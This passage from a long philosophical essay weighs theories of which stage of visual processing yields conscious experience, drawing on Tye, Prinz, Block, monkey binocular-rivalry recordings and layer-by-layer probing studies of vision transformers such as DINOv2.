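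These tests are persuasive where researchers have carried them out, but they don't cover every influence on vision, and some of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as cognition penetrating perception. Firestone and Scholl think shifting attention is often like moving the eyes, because it changes what the visual system receives and not how it works. But attention can also select a feature. Someone searching for a red coat responds more strongly to red across the whole scene. Block counts attention to features as a case of cognitive penetration, and he thinks such penetration is common. Stokes, in *Introduction*, goes further and wants to replace modularity with "malleability" as the standard view of perception. Predictive processing theories, on which expectations shape perception at many stages, are also hard to reconcile with a visual module that cognition can't affect.

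Even if experiments settled exactly which processes are encapsulated, we would still not know which of them produce experience. Mandelbaum (2014) wrote that anyone who thinks knowing that a tree is an elm can change how it looks is committed, at least on the face of it, to a claim about how cognition affects perception. He has since loosened that connection, arguing in *Modularist explanations of experience and other illusions* that how people experience illusions is a separate matter from encapsulation. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the visual system might take in the belief that the lines are equal but give it too little weight to change the result, so the lines would still look unequal even though the process was not encapsulated. Conversely, the experience could change even if the process were fully encapsulated, if something outside the module contributed to the experience.

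Nonconceptual content also doesn't require encapsulation, because cognition can influence a process without adding a concept to its result. For example, a goal that makes the visual system respond more strongly to red may change only the strength of the response. Raftopoulos and Müller treat encapsulated mechanisms as both necessary and sufficient for nonconceptual content, so they exclude shapes that the brain computes with help from cognition. To justify this, they need to show that the process uses concepts to represent those shapes, not just that cognition affects it.

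### Borders of format and architecture

Block accepts a real division between perception and cognition, but he bases it on the kind of representation involved rather than on encapsulation. He especially emphasizes the representation's *format*, the structure of whatever does the representing. A photograph and a sentence can both convey that one edge of an object is higher than another, with very different structures. Block holds that perception is by nature iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional. A representation is *iconic* when, roughly, its parts stand for parts of the scene, as the cells in Tye's array do. It is *nonpropositional* when it lacks the structure that allows a sentence to be negated or joined to another by "or".

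One argument for this last feature, from Block, is that people can think that a stripe is brown or green but cannot see it as brown-or-green. If an experimenter shows a house to one eye and a face to the other, viewers see the house and the face in alternation, rather than something that is a house or a face. Mandelbaum replies that Block confuses what perception can represent with what it can process. The visual system might use a sentence-like format but lack a process that builds "or" into its results. This reply weakens the argument considerably, because we observe only what people end up seeing, and a limit on processing would give the same result as a limit on format.

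Even if Block is right, format doesn't identify Tye's level. Block holds that all perception is iconic, including unconscious perception, so representations in the retina, the primal sketch and the dorsal stream could all have the same format as those of the surfaces people experience. Cognition may use iconic representations too, since Block claims only that being iconic isn't part of cognition's nature. He also believes that people can be phenomenally conscious of something they can't cognitively access. If so, a representation could have the right format for experience even if its content isn't poised in Tye's sense.

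The philosopher E. J. Green proposes that the border between perception and thought lies in their architecture, meaning how the systems are organised. In his view, perceptual processes can work with only a limited set of dimensions, such as hue and orientation. A belief may change how a process uses those dimensions, but it cannot add a new one. Thought has no such fixed set and can relate an object's tilt to its price or owner. Green's proposal has an advantage over strict encapsulation, because a few influences from belief would not abolish the border. Block criticises the proposal, though he describes himself as friendly to the general approach.

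A border that allows some influence across it may be hard to place exactly, which matters for a theory of experience. Closer To Truth's *Tye's Irreducible Consciousness* reports that Tye now thinks phenomenal consciousness has no borderline cases. Partly for that reason, he no longer sees a plausible reductive account of it that isn't arbitrary. Encapsulation and availability both come in degrees, so anyone who used them to say where consciousness begins would have to choose a cut-off, and it is hard to see what could justify one cut-off over a slightly different one.

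### Needing and having concepts

The usual definition of nonconceptual content, on which the subject *need not* possess the relevant concepts, also has problems. The philosopher Jeff Speaks objected in 2005 that it picks out a type of state, and that we learn little from it about a particular person's experience.

Suppose the person at the table is a paint chemist with a precise concept of the brown of the dark stripes. Her experience still counts as having nonconceptual content, because someone without that concept could have the same type of experience. But her experience belongs to many types. It is an experience of a brown stripe, and it may also be an experience of a stripe she recognises as a particular pigment. The first type may require no concepts while the second does, and the definition leaves open which type to use.

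Because of the word "need", whether content is nonconceptual also depends on merely possible people. So if being nonconceptual is part of what makes content phenomenal, what it is like for the chemist to see the stripe depends partly on whether some possible person could have the same type of experience without her concepts. It would be odd if her current experience depended on that.

A natural repair draws on Tye's later essay, where he describes a nonconceptual state as one that a subject can be in without exercising concepts. We can then ask whether the chemist's experience involves her concept of the pigment, without considering other people. If her visual system would have produced the same state by the same process without the concept, then merely having the concept makes no difference. But this version is still about the state rather than its content.

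Alex Byrne raised the remaining problem for the PANIC theory in 2003, when he examined its use of nonconceptual content. If "nonconceptual" describes only how a subject comes to be in a state, a belief could have exactly the same content as an experience. Beliefs have no phenomenal character on Tye's theory, so the content by itself could not be the phenomenal character. "Poised" has the same problem, because it describes what a state is ready to do. The theory would then amount to the claim that experience is ordinary content in a special role. Block similarly says that perceptual and cognitive states can share the same contents, so "nonconceptual content" does not name a kind of content.

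Tye published a short reply, Tye (2003), in *The Panic Theory*, and his later essay grants the central point. On the usual definition, he says, the content of an experience could also be the content of another person's thought, or even of a thought that the same person has. He sees three options for someone who thinks that experiences are nonconceptual states:

1. Experiences have the same kind of content as thoughts.
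2. They have a different kind of content, which makes distinctions as fine as those that thoughts make.
3. Their content is coarser than that of thoughts, which is the "robustly nonconceptual" content of his later theory.

He rejects the first two because he doubts that a state could have such finely divided content without being built from concepts. The third option answers Byrne if thought has finer content than experience, so that no belief could share the content of an experience. Some philosophers deny this, holding that beliefs about coriander and cilantro have the same content and differ only in how the believer thinks of the plant. On their view, beliefs could also have Tye's coarse content, and the objection would return.

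Coarse content doesn't identify a stage of processing, since retinal registrations of light intensity could have it too. Tye would still need to appeal to availability to exclude them, as he does to exclude the dorsal stream.

### What each criterion would require in a model

Block warns that his evidence applies most clearly to actual creatures, and he is less certain what it implies for robots. All five criteria need the same caution, since some apply to artificial systems much better than others.

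To find the *last stage of a module*, we would have to show that specialised processing of the picture ends at a particular stage and that later components use the result. The system's design alone would not show this. The connector between a vision encoder and a language model is an obvious place to look, but the encoder may compute the tilt of the striped object many layers earlier, or the language model may compute it later.

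*Encapsulation* is the easiest to test. We can keep the photograph the same, change the question or the preceding text, and see whether the activations at a given stage change. They cannot change in an encoder that receives only the image, so every layer of such an encoder passes, and the test doesn't favour any one of them. What the encoder learned in training also affects all its activations. We would have to decide whether to treat this learning as part of the module's own store of information, like the assumptions about light built into human vision, or as outside knowledge.

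Applying *availability to belief* to these systems requires a substitute for belief, because it is controversial whether they have beliefs or desires. A reasonable substitute is whatever the system draws on to answer questions and choose actions over a wide range of tasks. A probe alone could not show that the system uses tilt information this way, so we would have to alter that information at a given layer and check that the system's answers about which edge is nearer changed to match. DF's case shows why a range of tasks matters. A robot might use tilt to position its gripper even though the information never reached the part that answers questions. We would also have to test the network without retraining it, because further training could probably make the output of almost any layer usable, just as new connections in the brain could make light intensity available to belief.

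*Nonconceptual content* depends on what counts as a concept in a model. Following Evans, we could look for distinctions that a stage makes but that the rest of the system cannot combine freely with other information. For instance, a layer might separate two browns even though the model could not use the difference in an inference or apply it to a new object. Speaks's objection is a reason to run this test on the system in question, since we could learn nothing about it from the abilities of some other possible network. Format is easier to examine, at least at first. Patch vectors form a grid, but attention mixes information across it, so the grid alone does not make them iconic.

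*Introspection* does not carry over to models. Language models learn from text in which people describe how things look to them, so a model can produce a similar description of the striped object whether or not there is anything it is like for the model to process the photograph. In humans, the link between a level of processing and experience depends on reports of how things look. The other four criteria could at most identify a stage in a model that resembles Tye's output level in its position, content and use.

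## Evidence from human vision on which level is experienced

People can say how things look to them, so researchers can compare the content of experience with what each stage of vision represents. The linguist Ray Jackendoff made this comparison using Marr's stages in *Consciousness and the Computational Mind* (1987), eight years before Tye's book. He concluded that experience matches the middle stage, the two-and-a-half-D sketch.

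### Ruling out the early and late stages

Jackendoff argued by elimination that visual experience corresponds to the intermediate stage of processing. Early stages register changes in light intensity and short stretches of edge, each in a small part of the scene, but we don't see a scatter of unconnected edges. The description in Marr's last stage is independent of viewpoint, so it would stay the same if a viewer walked around an object, even though the object would look different. Only the intermediate stage describes connected surfaces from a particular viewpoint, as experience does.

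The philosopher Jesse Prinz supports this argument with evidence from neuroscience in an essay for the National Humanities Center. He associates low-level vision with V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and intermediate-level vision with a group of areas from V2 to V7. Several findings count against V1 as the site of experience. When two colours alternate quickly enough, people see one fused colour, but V1 still responds to them as two distinct colours. V1 also seems not to respond to some contours that people see easily. The brain's response to a blink is suppressed only from V3 onwards, so V1 activity cannot explain why people fail to notice their own blinks.

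The late stages have a different problem because they discard details that people experience. Many of their neurons respond to an object in much the same way whatever its size, position or orientation, and some respond equally whether it faces left or right. A single neuron may respond to a whole face, although viewers can attend to the nose or the mouth separately. Prinz finds the same pattern in hearing. Listeners hear words joined into phrases, which early auditory stages don't represent, and also hear the speaker's accent and pitch, which late stages discard.

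This evidence works better against V1 than against the late stages. A single neuron that responds to a face anywhere in view can't indicate where the face is, but a large group of such neurons might, if each responds slightly more strongly to some positions than others. Elimination also assumes that one level supplies everything in an experience. If the middle stages supplied surfaces and later ones supplied something else, no stage would match the whole experience, and ruling out every stage that failed to match would be a mistake.

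### What attention adds

People don't experience everything the middle stages represent, and Jackendoff's proposal doesn't explain what makes some of these representations conscious. Prinz proposes, in his attended intermediate-level representation theory, that a person has a conscious experience when, and only when, attention acts on an intermediate-level representation. By "attention" he means the process that makes a representation available to working memory, the short-term store that people use to report and think about what they perceive. Kemmerer (2015), in *Are we ever aware of concepts*, points out that the representation need not enter working memory. Someone can experience a brief flash of light without thinking about it afterwards.

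Some of Prinz's evidence comes from unilateral neglect, in which damage to the right side of the brain, often in the parietal lobe, leaves people unaware of things on their left. Pictures they fail to notice can still activate late stages of vision. Mole (2013), reviewing Prinz's *The Conscious Brain* (2012), discusses a patient who looked at two pictures of a house, one of which had flames coming from a window on the left. She could see no difference between them, but consistently preferred the house that wasn't on fire. Her visual system evidently represented the flames. On Prinz's theory, she didn't experience them because attention had not made that representation available to working memory.

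The same patient's choice is a problem for Tye, because the representation of the flames seems to have combined with her beliefs and desires to produce it. If that counts as a direct impact on the belief/desire system, the content was poised, and Tye's theory wrongly implies that she experienced the flames. Tye could reply that the impact was indirect, since she formed no belief about a fire. He would then need a test for directness that doesn't depend on whether the person is conscious of the content. Mole raises a similar difficulty for Prinz. Psychologists define working memory partly by its role in "executive control", so Prinz needs an account of executive control that excludes the influence of the flames without assuming a conscious subject.

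Prinz and Tye disagree about more than attention. Prinz places conscious content partway through perception, with further stages of vision after it. If those later stages belong to the same module, Tye would say the representation Prinz picks out isn't sensory. Prinz also defines the conscious level by its integrated content and point of view, and doesn't ask whether the viewer needs concepts to have that content.

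Tye holds that people in Sperling's experiment experience all twelve letters before the tone sounds. Prinz can agree only if attention spreads over the whole display and makes all twelve available to working memory.

An experiment by the psychologists David Soto, Teemu Mäntylä and Juha Silvanto challenges Prinz's use of working memory. They showed people a pattern and masked it so that nobody consciously saw it. People could still use its orientation when guessing whether a second, visible pattern was tilted relative to the first. The experimenters concluded that working memory had held the unseen orientation. Prinz replies that a separate, more fragile visual store held it. That is possible, but his theory is hard to test unless he can identify the two stores without asking what people experienced.

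The philosopher Austen Clark has suggested that phenomenal character may appear at preattentive stages, which operate before attention selects anything. In visual search, a red bar among green bars stands out at once, however many green bars there are, so the visual system must register differences in colour across the display before the viewer attends to any one bar. Prinz can accept this result and say that people experience the colours only when they attend to them. Search times can't settle the matter, because someone could find the red bar quickly whether or not preattentive states have phenomenal character.

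### Two pictures and one percept

When each eye receives a different picture, people see the two pictures alternate every few seconds, although neither picture changes. This effect, called binocular rivalry, lets researchers separate the stimulus from the percept, which is what the viewer currently sees. A neuron that responds only to the stimulus should keep firing at the same rate when the view switches, while a neuron that follows the percept should change its rate.

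The best-known recordings come from monkeys. In *Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry* (1996), Leopold and Logothetis trained two monkeys to press levers to report which of two gratings they saw. Each eye was shown a different grating, and the two were at right angles. To check the monkeys' reports, the experimenters sometimes faded out one grating and showed the other to both eyes, so that there was a correct answer. The monkeys were right more than 95 per cent of the time. The lengths of time they saw each grating during rivalry, relative to the average, also had a similar spread to those of human viewers.

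The experimenters recorded from 101 neurons in V1, V2 and V4. Sheinberg and Logothetis (1997), in *The role of temporal cortical areas in perceptual organization*, then used rivalry to study the late visual areas of the temporal lobe, where neurons respond to complex shapes. One eye received a sunburst pattern and the other a picture such as a face or an animal. The monkeys had learned to pull one lever for the sunburst, another for the other pictures, and neither for a blend of the two. Logothetis (1998), in *Single units and conscious vision*, reviewed the whole series. The share of neurons whose activity changed with the monkey's report rose steeply from early to late areas:

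| Area | Stage | Neurons that changed with the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V1 and V2 | Early | 18% (6 of 33) |
| V4 | Middle | 38% (26 of 68) |
| MT, which responds to motion | Middle | 43% |
| Inferior temporal cortex and superior temporal sulcus | Late | About 90% |

The experimenters could not reliably tell V1 neurons from V2 neurons, so the first row includes an area that Prinz counts as intermediate. Neurons whose firing changed with the report also did not always fire more when their preferred stimulus was visible. Six of the 26 neurons in V4 fired most when their preferred orientation was hidden, and eight had shown no preference in ordinary viewing. In the late areas, no neuron fired only while its stimulus was hidden. Logothetis took this as a sign that the conflict between the eyes is settled by that stage, and therefore that activity there might be the physical correlate of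 conscious perception.

These results fit poorly with the intermediate-level view. V4 and MT are among the areas where Prinz thinks visual experience arises, yet most neurons recorded there responded the same way whether or not the monkey saw their stimulus. Activity in the late areas, which he rules out, matched what the monkey saw far more closely.

Defenders can reply that experience needs only some of the neurons in the middle areas. Logothetis himself suggests that a subset of the neurons that respond to a stimulus may produce conscious vision. If Prinz is right, many middle-stage neurons should go on representing a picture that attention has not made available. But defenders must then say which neurons matter. Prinz proposes that they are the ones that attention causes to fire in step with a gamma rhythm, above about 30 cycles per second. Kemmerer, who is sympathetic to the theory,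 objects that gamma activity in the middle areas doesn't reliably follow what people report seeing. Gamma activity also rises sharply in late areas, including some that contribute to concepts, though on Prinz's theory these areas should show no sign of consciousness.

Another reply concerns what the late neurons represent. *Why content matters*, a discussion of rivalry research, gives the hypothetical example of a sunburst that could be yellow or red.

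During binocular rivalry, the colours and edges a viewer sees change along with the overall shape. Neurons late in the visual system that respond to a shape do so largely regardless of its colour or brightness, so their activity can explain why someone sees a sunburst and not a face, but not why the sunburst looks yellow.

This is a good reason to doubt that the late areas carry the whole content of experience. It doesn't show that the middle areas do, because late neurons might still account for the difference between seeing a face and seeing a sunburst. *Why content matters* concludes that visual experience involves several levels. If so, that would undermine both Jackendoff's argument by elimination and the claim for the late areas.

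The percentages in the table aren't directly comparable across areas, because the experimenters used gratings for the early areas and complex pictures for the late ones. In MT, small changes to the stimuli can alter how strongly a given neuron follows the percept, so the share of neurons that follow it is not a fixed property of an area.

The neurons in the late areas might also have been responding to the lever presses the monkeys used to report what they saw. *A new no-report paradigm reveals that face cells encode both consciously perceived and suppressed stimuli* describes an experiment that removed the levers and inferred what the monkeys saw from their eye movements. A high proportion of neurons in face-selective parts of the inferior temporal cortex still followed the percept, so reporting can't explain the earlier result. But these neurons also carried information about the picture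 the monkey wasn't seeing, so even a late area represents more than the animal sees.

### Damage to middle and late areas

Brain damage can show whether an experience depends on an area. Damage to different middle areas can remove colour, motion or shape from what people see while leaving other features in place. Prinz's view predicts these selective losses. However, a damaged area also stops sending information to later ones, so damage to V4 would remove the experience of colour even if that experience arose at a late stage that relied on input from V4.

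A better test is damage that affects a late stage and spares the middle ones. Associative agnosia, which damage to the inferior temporal cortex can cause, comes close. People with this condition can accurately describe an object's shape, or even draw it, but can't say what the object is. They might draw every tooth of a key without recognising it as a key. DF, by contrast, can't consciously see shapes.

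A defender of the intermediate level would say that these people still have the visual experience and have lost only the ability to recognise what they see. But the philosopher Tim Bayne concluded in 2009 that their experience is incomplete. He thinks recognition is part of visual experience, because knowing what an object is changes what it is like to see it.

Prinz accepts that something may be missing from the experience, but he explains this without appealing to recognition. Someone who doesn't know what an object is may have trouble grouping its parts, and the images and actions that usually go with it don't come to mind. The missing elements would then all be sensory or bodily, as in his account of the puzzle picture.

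We can't tell from the drawings which of these explanations is right. An accurate drawing shows that the person has information about surfaces and edges, but not that the object looks the same to them as it does to everyone else. A decisive case would be someone who lacked only recognition and had normal grouping, imagery and feelings. If that person's experience differed from other people's, Prinz's explanation would be wrong. But injuries are seldom that selective, and it would be hard to show that the person's imagery was normal.

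### Whether concepts can be conscious

Kemmerer defends what he calls the conservative view, on which people are conscious only of sensory, motor and emotional states, and never of concepts. He counts Tye among its supporters. One of his main targets is the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who holds that concepts can be conscious.

Dehaene cites recordings from single neurons in the human anterior temporal lobe. Some of these neurons respond to one famous person, such as Bill Clinton, whether the patient sees a photograph, a portrait or a line drawing. Their firing also tracks whether the patient reports seeing the picture. Dehaene takes such activity to reveal the contents of consciousness. Kemmerer replies that a neuron's activity can accompany an experience even if what the neuron represents is not part of it. The same reply applies to the late neurons in the rivalry experiments, whose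 activity might match the percept because earlier stages have already determined it.

Kemmerer cites the effects of brain damage as evidence that the concept is absent from the experience. People with damage to the anterior temporal lobes often can't recognise famous faces, but they still consciously see them. He infers that neurons there help to identify a person without contributing directly to the experience.

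McClelland and Bayne, in *Concepts, contents, and consciousness*, object that Kemmerer's reasoning would also exclude colour. After damage to the relevant visual areas, people can still see objects without experiencing their colour, yet colour is part of normal visual experience. Cases in which people see a face without recognising it show only that recognition isn't essential to seeing faces. This objection defeats Kemmerer's inference, but it doesn't establish that recognition is part of normal experience. People who lose colour vision report that things no longer look coloured, and the dispute is about whether losing recognition has any comparable effect on how things look.

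Kemmerer also argues that experiences are specific, whereas concepts are general. A person always sees a particular chair from a particular angle, but the concept of a chair covers all chairs from all angles. He asks what it could be like to experience the general property of being a chair. McClelland and Bayne reply that redness is general too, and people experience it by seeing the redness of a particular thing. In the same way, someone might experience an object as a chair only while also experiencing its shape and colour from a certain viewpoint.

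McClelland and Bayne also cite evidence that people pick up some general properties at a glance, such as whether a scene is a beach or a forest, or the average mood of a crowd. Some philosophers also think that people who see Sperling's display experience the unreported items as letters without experiencing which letters they are, though Block disagrees. Such findings make it unsafe to assume that every property in experience is as specific as an exact shade, though McClelland and Bayne don't claim that the findings prove that general properties enter experience.

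The reply about chairs also exposes a gap in Jackendoff's argument by elimination. People always see things from a viewpoint, so a viewpoint-free model can't be the whole content of a visual experience. It could still be part of that content if it always occurred with surfaces seen from a viewpoint. To rule this out, a defender of the intermediate level has to show that the model adds nothing to what the experience is like.

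In Kemmerer's example, someone suddenly sees a bicycle, and their brain represents the shapes and colours of its parts and also activates the concept of a bicycle. He holds that only the representation of shapes and colours is conscious, so researchers should look for a difference between the neural activity that goes with seeing the bicycle and the activity that goes with recognising it. He wrote in 2015 that nobody had yet investigated this rigorously.

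### Sensory and frontal areas

Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory places the activity that makes a content conscious largely in a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. This network makes the content available for memory, speech and decisions. Integrated information theory, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a certain kind of integrated causal structure. Its supporters expect to find that structure mainly towards the back of the cortex.

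In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories working with supporters of both theories, published a direct test in *Nature*. After fixing the theories' conflicting predictions in advance, the researchers showed 256 people clearly visible pictures for different lengths of time and recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull. The workspace theory predicts that frontal areas respond when a picture appears and again when it disappears. Integrated information theory predicts that areas at the back of the brain stay active and synchronised for as long as the picture is visible.

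The results didn't fully support either theory. Activity in visual areas at the back and side of the brain lasted as long as the picture was shown, but the researchers didn't find the lasting synchronisation that integrated information theory predicts. Parts of the frontal cortex carried information about a picture's category, such as whether it showed a face, but little about some other features that people experience. The expected frontal response to a picture's disappearance was mostly missing.

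The result fits the idea that sensory areas carry the detail of visual experience, but it doesn't show that experience lies at Tye's level, because those areas include late stages as well as middle ones. All the participants could see the pictures clearly, so the experiment didn't compare seen with unseen pictures. The category information in the frontal cortex also might come from thinking about a picture rather than seeing it.

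### A location or an explanation

Even if experience always matched intermediate representations, being intermediate might not help make them conscious. Mole distinguishes two readings of Prinz. On the modest reading, availability to working memory makes a representation conscious, and in humans only intermediate representations happen to be available to it. On the ambitious reading, being intermediate is itself part of what makes the representation conscious.

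Mole favours the modest reading, partly because a young man with schizophrenia described seeing a flat scene made up of hundreds of pieces. He had to study the pieces before he could tell how far away anything was. If his report was accurate, he was conscious of something more fragmentary than Prinz's intermediate level, and the ambitious reading rules out such an experience.

But Prinz sometimes relies on the ambitious reading. GY, who has blindsight (the ability to respond to things he doesn't consciously see), seems able to attend to objects without being conscious of them. This should be impossible if attention were enough for consciousness. Part of Prinz's answer is that GY may not form intermediate representations of those objects. That answer works only if a representation must be intermediate to become conscious, even with attention.

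Recordings and studies of brain damage can link experience to a level, and so can support the modest reading. The ambitious reading is harder to support with this evidence because a representation's level tends to vary with its content, its connections to other areas and its availability for report. To find out which of these matters, researchers would have to change one and hold the others fixed.

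Prinz thinks the intermediate level is the conscious one because consciousness exists to make information available for decisions about what to do, and such decisions depend on where things are in relation to the person. The dorsal stream complicates this explanation, because its viewer-centred representations also guide action, mostly outside awareness. Prinz can reply that choosing which object to pick up is different from controlling the grip. If so, being viewer-centred isn't enough to make a representation conscious, and the explanation depends on which later processes can use the representation.

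## What the layers of a vision encoder represent

A vision encoder gives no reports of how things look. Researchers can compare its layers with the two-and-a-half-D sketch only by measuring what each layer carries and what the rest of the network does with it. A layer that played the same part as Marr's sketch should pass four tests:

1. A simple probe can read the depth and orientation of the visible surface at each place in the image, and can find the edges where either of them changes abruptly.
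2. These values are relative to the viewer, so they change when the camera moves.
3. Later stages of the network use them.
4. A simple probe reads the categories of objects much less well at this layer than at later ones.

The test for category has to be a comparison, because the shape of a surface is evidence of the object's category. A chair and a dog have differently shaped surfaces, so a powerful enough probe could tell them apart using a layer that records surfaces in detail.

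### Surfaces read from several layers at once

*Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* describes Probe3D, a set of experiments by El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024). They trained probes on a range of image models, without altering the models, to predict the depth and the *surface normal* at every pixel. The surface normal is the direction perpendicular to the surface, so it gives the surface's orientation. The pictures showed indoor scenes and single objects.

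The models differed in their training, and three of them come up repeatedly in later work. DINOv2 learns from pictures alone to produce similar vectors for different crops of the same picture. MAE (masked autoencoder) learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture. CLIP learns to match pictures to captions.

Probes on DINOv2 gave the best depth maps, with details as fine as a cow's ear, and Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, came close. Probes on CLIP and MAE gave blurred maps that reflected little more than general regularities, such as floors usually being near the camera. Even models trained to estimate depth did worse than DINOv2.

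Models that estimated depth well also estimated surface orientation well. But DINOv2's errors on the two tasks were only weakly correlated, at 0.37 across images and 0.13 across pixels. El Banani and colleagues think depth and orientation depend on different visual cues, even though a surface's orientation is the way its depth changes from place to place.

We can't locate a level from these results, because the probe read several layers together. El Banani and colleagues chose this design because a model might represent depth in more than one place. That makes sense for testing whether a model carries depth information at all, but a high score could come from any one layer or a combination.

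Probe3D also bears on whether the representation is relative to the viewer. It compared two photographs of the same object or scene by matching each patch in one to the patch in the other with the most similar vector. Most models found the right matches after a small change of viewpoint but did very badly after a large one. Stable Diffusion and SAM, a model that outlines objects, fell from among the best to the worst as the change grew.

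El Banani and colleagues present this as a limitation, since a model that represented an object's three-dimensional shape should recognise the same point from any side. They suggest that the models may hold a separate representation for each view. For our purposes, this dependence on viewpoint is closer to a success, because the entries in Marr's sketch also change as the viewer moves.

They also offer a less interesting explanation, that the models are simply good at describing images. Two details support it. Matching also failed when one picture of a toy eagle was rotated in its own plane, which leaves the distance of every surface unchanged. When Stable Diffusion matched parts of chairs wrongly, it tended to confuse one leg with another, or one corner of the seat with another. Its vectors seem to combine a part's position in the picture with the kind of part it is, and Marr's sketch does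 not represent kinds of parts.

A probe for an object's pose would test something else. In *ImageNet3D*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had people mark how far each of more than 86,000 objects was turned from a standard pose for its category. To find a kettle's pose in this sense, a probe needs information about which side the spout is on. A layer could encode the slant of every visible part of the kettle without making the spout's side explicit, so pose belongs with Marr's description of whole objects.

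### DINOv2 from layer to layer

To find a level, researchers have to probe one layer at a time. In *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) did this for the 24-layer model DINOv2-Large, using photographs of indoor scenes.

The first probes read four layers together, to test how easily depth could be extracted. With a linear probe applied to each patch separately, 92 per cent of DINOv2's depth estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, compared with 60 per cent for MAE. A larger probe that could combine patches raised these figures to 95 and 70 per cent. So in MAE, more of the information about a patch's depth is spread over other patches. DINOv2 fits the description of the sketch better, because each cell of the sketch gives the depth of whatever lies in that cell's direction.

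The joint probe also gave a first indication of where the depth information was. About 72 per cent of its weight fell on layers 12 and 18, and only 10 per cent on layer 24. (This is a rough guide, since a probe can give a layer less weight just because its activations are larger.)

Zhou and colleagues then trained separate linear probes on single layers for three tasks. The orientation probe did best at layer 18 and the depth probe at layer 21. The probe for *segmentation*, which assigns each part of the picture to one of 40 categories, did best at layer 24, the last. Probe performance therefore peaks earlier for surfaces than for categories, as it should if the encoder's layers resemble Marr's stages.

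However, segmentation improves steadily while depth is still approaching its peak, so layers 18 and 21 already carry some information about category. The peaks therefore don't mark the ends of stages. Zhou and colleagues also scaled each curve to its own highest point, so we can compare where the curves peak but can't tell whether depth is easier to read than category at a given layer.

An older study, *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024), suggests that category is still hard to read at this depth, at least for some objects. It classified patches by finding the most similar patches in labelled pictures, without training a probe to pick out useful directions. In a 12-layer DINOv2, the overlap between the regions labelled "bus" and the real buses scored 0.059 out of 1 at layer 9 and 0.729 at layer 12.

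Layer 9 of 12 is as far through the network as layer 18 of 24, where orientation was easiest to read. If features develop at similar relative depths in the two sizes of DINOv2, surface orientation is easiest to read shortly before harder categories such as *bus* become prominent. That stage is the best candidate in these results for something like Marr's sketch. But this inference combines two models and two ways of reading them, and a linear probe might detect buses at an earlier layer than a comparison of whole vectors does.

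DINOv2's successor shows much less of a late decline. In the largest model that *DINOv3* (2025) describes, classification and segmentation improve smoothly over the layers. Scene depth is easiest to read around layer 32, but the last layer is only slightly worse. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) found that in the smaller DINOv3-Large, scene depth became steadily more predictable through to the last layer. But that study fitted a new regression to each picture, so a good fit shows only that the vectors vary with depth within a picture. An ordinary probe also requires the same direction to stand for depth in every picture.

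### Edges

Zhou and colleagues did not probe for edges, the remaining part of the sketch. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, probed for both edges and depth in a vision transformer trained only to classify pictures. The model was the size described earlier, with 196 patches and 12 layers.

For edges, the probe classified each patch by whether it touched an outline that people had drawn on the picture. People outline objects but don't mark every change in depth or slant, so these labels only approximate the edges in Marr's sketch. The score (1 is perfect) rose from 0.46 before the first layer to 0.82 at layer 3, peaked at 0.83 at layer 5, and fell to 0.62 by layer 12. Sanghavi ran the same test on a copy of the network with random weights and got about 0.60 at most layers, so the last layer of the trained network scored hardly better than most layers of the untrained one.

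The depth estimates were off by an average of 1.13 metres before the first layer, 0.88 metres at layers 5 and 8, and 0.99 metres at layer 12. The random network's error was as low as about 1.1 metres, probably because the network still had information about each patch's position, and the bottom of an indoor photograph usually shows something near. Even at layers 5 and 8, training reduced the error by only about a fifth.

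The scores don't support Sanghavi's conclusion that depth emerges two to three layers after edges, which the paper attributes to depth requiring information from the whole picture. The depth error was the same at layer 5, where edges peaked, as at layer 8. A more flexible probe recovered depth best at layer 6 and edges best at layers 6 and 7.

Sanghavi also compares this sequence with the visual cortex, where early areas respond to edges and later ones to depth and shape. The comparison is only an analogy, because the study includes no brain recordings, and it also depends on the delay, which is doubtful. To match layers with brain areas, researchers would need to show the same pictures to the encoder and to people or animals, then measure how well each layer's activations predicted the activity in each area.

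An edge in depth also has a nearer side. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether probes could distinguish figure from background, which swap when a drawing is seen first as a vase and then as two faces. In most of the models, probes did best on intermediate layers. Probes on early layers beat chance with natural photographs but fell to about chance in tests of generalisation, apparently because they had picked up features that tend to accompany figures in photographs. The random network's depth score has a similar explanation, which is a reason to distrust a moderate depth score in any early layer.

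### Which patches belong together

Tye's map needs some way to mark which cells belong to the same thing. Psychologists call this *object binding*. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for it by training a probe on pairs of patches. For patches with vectors x and y, the probability that they belong to the same object is

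p(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices and b is a number, all learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe multiplies features of one patch by features of the other, much as attention does when it scores a pair of patches. A probe that only added features of the two patches did significantly worse, as we would expect for a relation between them.

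In DINOv2-Large the probe was right 90.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for always answering "different objects". A probe that classified each patch and then compared the classes did less well, so the vectors contain information beyond category.

Li and colleagues also tried the probe on a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In early layers it grouped patches with similar surfaces, such as parts of the cars and the boat's hull. In middle layers it picked out individual objects, and in later layers it increasingly grouped all the cars together. Position in the picture also became harder to read in deeper layers. They tested only one picture, but the result fits the idea that a stage organised by place and individual object comes before one organised by category.

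*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) argues that the overall accuracy hides a limitation. The probe is less likely to bind two patches of the same object the further apart they are. The probability falls roughly exponentially with distance, at a rate that does not depend on the object's size, until it reaches a floor above zero. A weaker part of the signal doesn't fade with distance, but it tracks the object's class. So the probe can group neighbouring patches of the striped object as parts of one thing. But if the object's top and bottom edges are far enough apart in the picture, the probe may have little evidence that they belong together except that they look like parts of the same kind of thing.

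Strong local grouping would be enough to represent continuous surfaces, which is most of what Marr's sketch does, but not whole shapes, which Tye also needs. A square, for example, depends on how all its sides are related, including those furthest apart.

### How training moves the peaks

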